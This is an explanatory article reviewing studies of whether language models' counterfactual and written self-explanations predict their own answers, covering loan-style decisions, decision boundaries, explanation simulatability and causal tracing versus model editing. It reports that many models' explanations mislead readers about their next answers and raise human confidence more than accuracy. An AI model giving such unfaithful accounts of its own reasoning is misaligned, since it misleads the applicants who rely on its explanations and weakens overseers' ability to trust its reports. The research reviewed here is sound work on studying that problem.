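A lender that judges applications with a language model could ask the model why it refused an applicant and what would have changed its answer, instead of using SHAP or a counterfactual search. The model would reply fluently to both questions. Researchers can check the second reply more directly than most explanations, because they can make the suggested change and ask the model again.

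### Making the change and asking again

To test this, researchers ask a model a question, such as whether a described person should get a loan. They then ask it to edit the description so that it would give the other answer. They give the edited description to the same model in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion weights. One task had 70 invented decisions, such as whether a 20-year-old woman should get a loan or medical treatment. In others, the models predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, judged whether movie reviews were positive, and solved school math problems. For math, the model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a given number.

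The table gives the percentage of rewritten inputs that produced the intended answer. It leaves out a small Gemma model that often failed to produce a usable rewrite.

| Model | Invented decisions | Income | Movie reviews | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 70B | 90 | 67 | 94 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 68 | 84 | 6 |
| Mistral 24B | 84 | 53 | 98 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B | 84 | 100 | 99 | 6 |
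| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84 | 34 | 92 | 3 |

The math results are the least relevant to decisions about people, because writing a problem with a particular answer is hard in itself. In one example, Llama 70B had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new version was 22, and the model answered 26.

The results depend on whether the model is tested in a new conversation. When the researchers left the earlier exchange in view, Llama 70B gave the intended answer to 99% of its rewritten income descriptions, up from 67% in a new conversation, and to 61% of its math problems, up from 13%. On the invented decisions, the rate fell from 90% to 77%. An applicant who asks a chatbot what she should change, and then asks in the same chat whether it would now approve her, may therefore get a different answer than if she applied afresh.

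Larger language models tend to be better at saying what would have changed their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on movie reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama's counterfactuals changed its own answer 4% of the time, and the largest Llama's did so 89% of the time. Across all the tests, this rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

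They also tried asking the model to list the words that had led to its answer and then change only those words. Compared with asking for the change directly, this raised the success rate in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other nine, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. The edits were usually smaller, though, and more often fell on words that human annotators had marked as important. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also got mixed results from a similar instruction, with which Llama 70B fell from 90% to 47% on the invented decisions. A model's own list of reasons can therefore be sensible without reliably leading it to a change that would reverse its answer.

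### Changes that are too large or too small

A model can pass this test with a useless suggestion. If it refused an applicant who had $25,000 in the bank, it could reply that it would have accepted her if she had $2 million. To find out how common this is, researchers need to know the smallest change that would have worked.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks with so few features that they could map exactly where a model's answer changed. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether she earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could ask about all 1,920 combinations. The other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each. The seven models included GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic.

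They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging over the features. The excess distance of a counterfactual is then

distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest one that works

Suppose a model values a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors below $1.5 million, but would value it above that price if it had 4,000 square feet. The distance between the two houses is about 0.03. If the model's counterfactual is instead the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.64, so the excess over the smaller change is about 0.61.

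The house is invented, but o3 proposed exactly that largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above $1.5 million. On all three tasks, every counterfactual o3 gave changed its answer, and the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease.

Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would work. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the models. Most of the proposed changes were now too small, though those that worked were much closer to the decision boundary than before. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

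One would expect both failures from a model that predicts fairly well which direction of change helps but estimates poorly where its own answer changes. It proposes a change large enough to be safe when asked for any change that works, but usually one that is too small when asked for the smallest. The second failure is worse for an applicant who relies on the answer. If she is told that $2 million would be enough, that is at least true, but if she is told that $26,000 would be enough when she needs $30,000, she will save the money and be refused again.

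### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the boundary was too unstable to find. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 70B and mapped its answers each time. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. This result also partly answers the objection in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a single run is weak evidence about a self-explanation, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

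The distance formula was not the obstacle either, at least for the strongest models. When the researchers showed models four houses and asked which was closest to a fifth, o3 was right every time, but Gemma 27B was right only 58% of the time.

The model does not seem to try to work out how it would itself answer. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B had written on the house task. In them, the model compared candidate houses and calculated the distances correctly, but treated the cut-off as if it belonged to some other model. Telling the model to predict its own answer to each candidate raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

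*Macro* (2026) trained models to prefer counterfactuals that changed the answer and stayed close to the original. This raised the success rate by 12.55% on average and made the edits slightly smaller, largely removing the trade-off between the two aims. The models tested in 2025 are at least a year old, and later ones may do better without special training.

A simpler remedy is for the lender to run each suggested change through its model before passing it on, and to try a larger change if the answer stays the same. This is the same search for the smallest change, except that the language model suggests the starting point. For a file with a few numerical features, the lender could test thousands of altered files without asking the model for an explanation.

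### Whether the explanation predicts the next answer

Most people ask a language model for a reason, and a reason can still tell them something about what would change the answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure how much. They call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets readers correctly predict the model's answers to altered questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Researchers can therefore score explanations on Woodward's requirement that they answer some question about what would have happened otherwise.

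In one example, GPT-4 said that a BLT was hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and most people in Morocco don't eat pork for religious reasons. Readers would expect it to say that pork belly was also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions, when readers thought an explanation settled how the model would answer a new question, they were right 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it gave its explanation before or after its answer. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

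These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because the readers might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

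(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the result would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, moral dilemmas and similar subjects. The two cases in a pair usually came from real data and differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, by 11% to 37% on this measure. By subject, the gain was smallest for moral dilemmas (6%) and largest for predicting diabetes (43%).

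Some explanations were misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors read the explanation and wrongly predicted the model's next answer. In one such case, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle was a good reason for the first answer, but a reader who relied on it would have predicted the second one wrongly.

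Chance variation in the answers accounts for some of the remaining errors, but not most. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have achieved 91%, while the explanations achieved 35%.

The predictors in that experiment were language models, and people may gain less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models did the predicting in the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. The human sample is small, but an explanation serves people badly if it makes them much more confident and barely more accurate when they are about to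 act on it.

### Predicting one's own behavior and another model's

In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanation predicted its next answer slightly better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, than an explanation by a different model that had given the same first answer. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They built a system that looks for odd behavior in a model's ordinary conversations and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the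 mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behavior, and trained models to answer them. The trained models improved greatly, including on kinds of prompts absent from their training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that was given the same conversations. But when they trained two small models to predict both their own behavior and each other's, each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

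Both results can be right, since one study compared written explanations from large models and the other compared yes-or-no predictions by small ones. Either way, an advantage of two to four points is small when explanations leave most prediction errors uncorrected.

Training models to give better reasons worked less well than training them to predict the effects of edits. The resulting explanations helped weaker readers (again language models) but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that an earlier training method, from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), also carried over poorly. It gained 35 points on questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, but only two on more general benchmark questions.

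Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. None of the tools helped Claude predict which edits would change the model's behavior. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

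### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

The gap between explaining an answer and changing it also appears when researchers edit a model to change what it says. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change that fact.

The researchers locate facts by causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. They then copy the activations of a few neighboring layers from the original run into the noisy run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry the fact.

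To change a fact, the researchers used ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and tested 652 facts at several layers.

Tracing did not predict which edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

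Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Editing where a fact is stored worked no better than editing elsewhere, so locating the fact doesn't settle where to edit it. The result also held for other editing methods and other models.

Hase and colleagues did find one task where tracing results were related to editing success. They kept the noise in the input and edited the model to give the true answer anyway, which closely matches what tracing measures. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

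*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) questions the reverse inference, that if editing part of a model changes a behaviour, the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch started with 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (components that pass information between words) that earlier methods had linked to truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful than simple edits to randomly chosen heads did. With the best edits the researchers could find, random heads often did just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of them each matched the effect of retraining across the whole model.

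Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are a few examples rather than a systematic test, but anyone relying on tracing to edit the fact would have to choose among three layers.

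How well tracing predicts where to edit may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested, and the correlation was only 0.33. The study therefore chose where to edit by testing edits at different layers.
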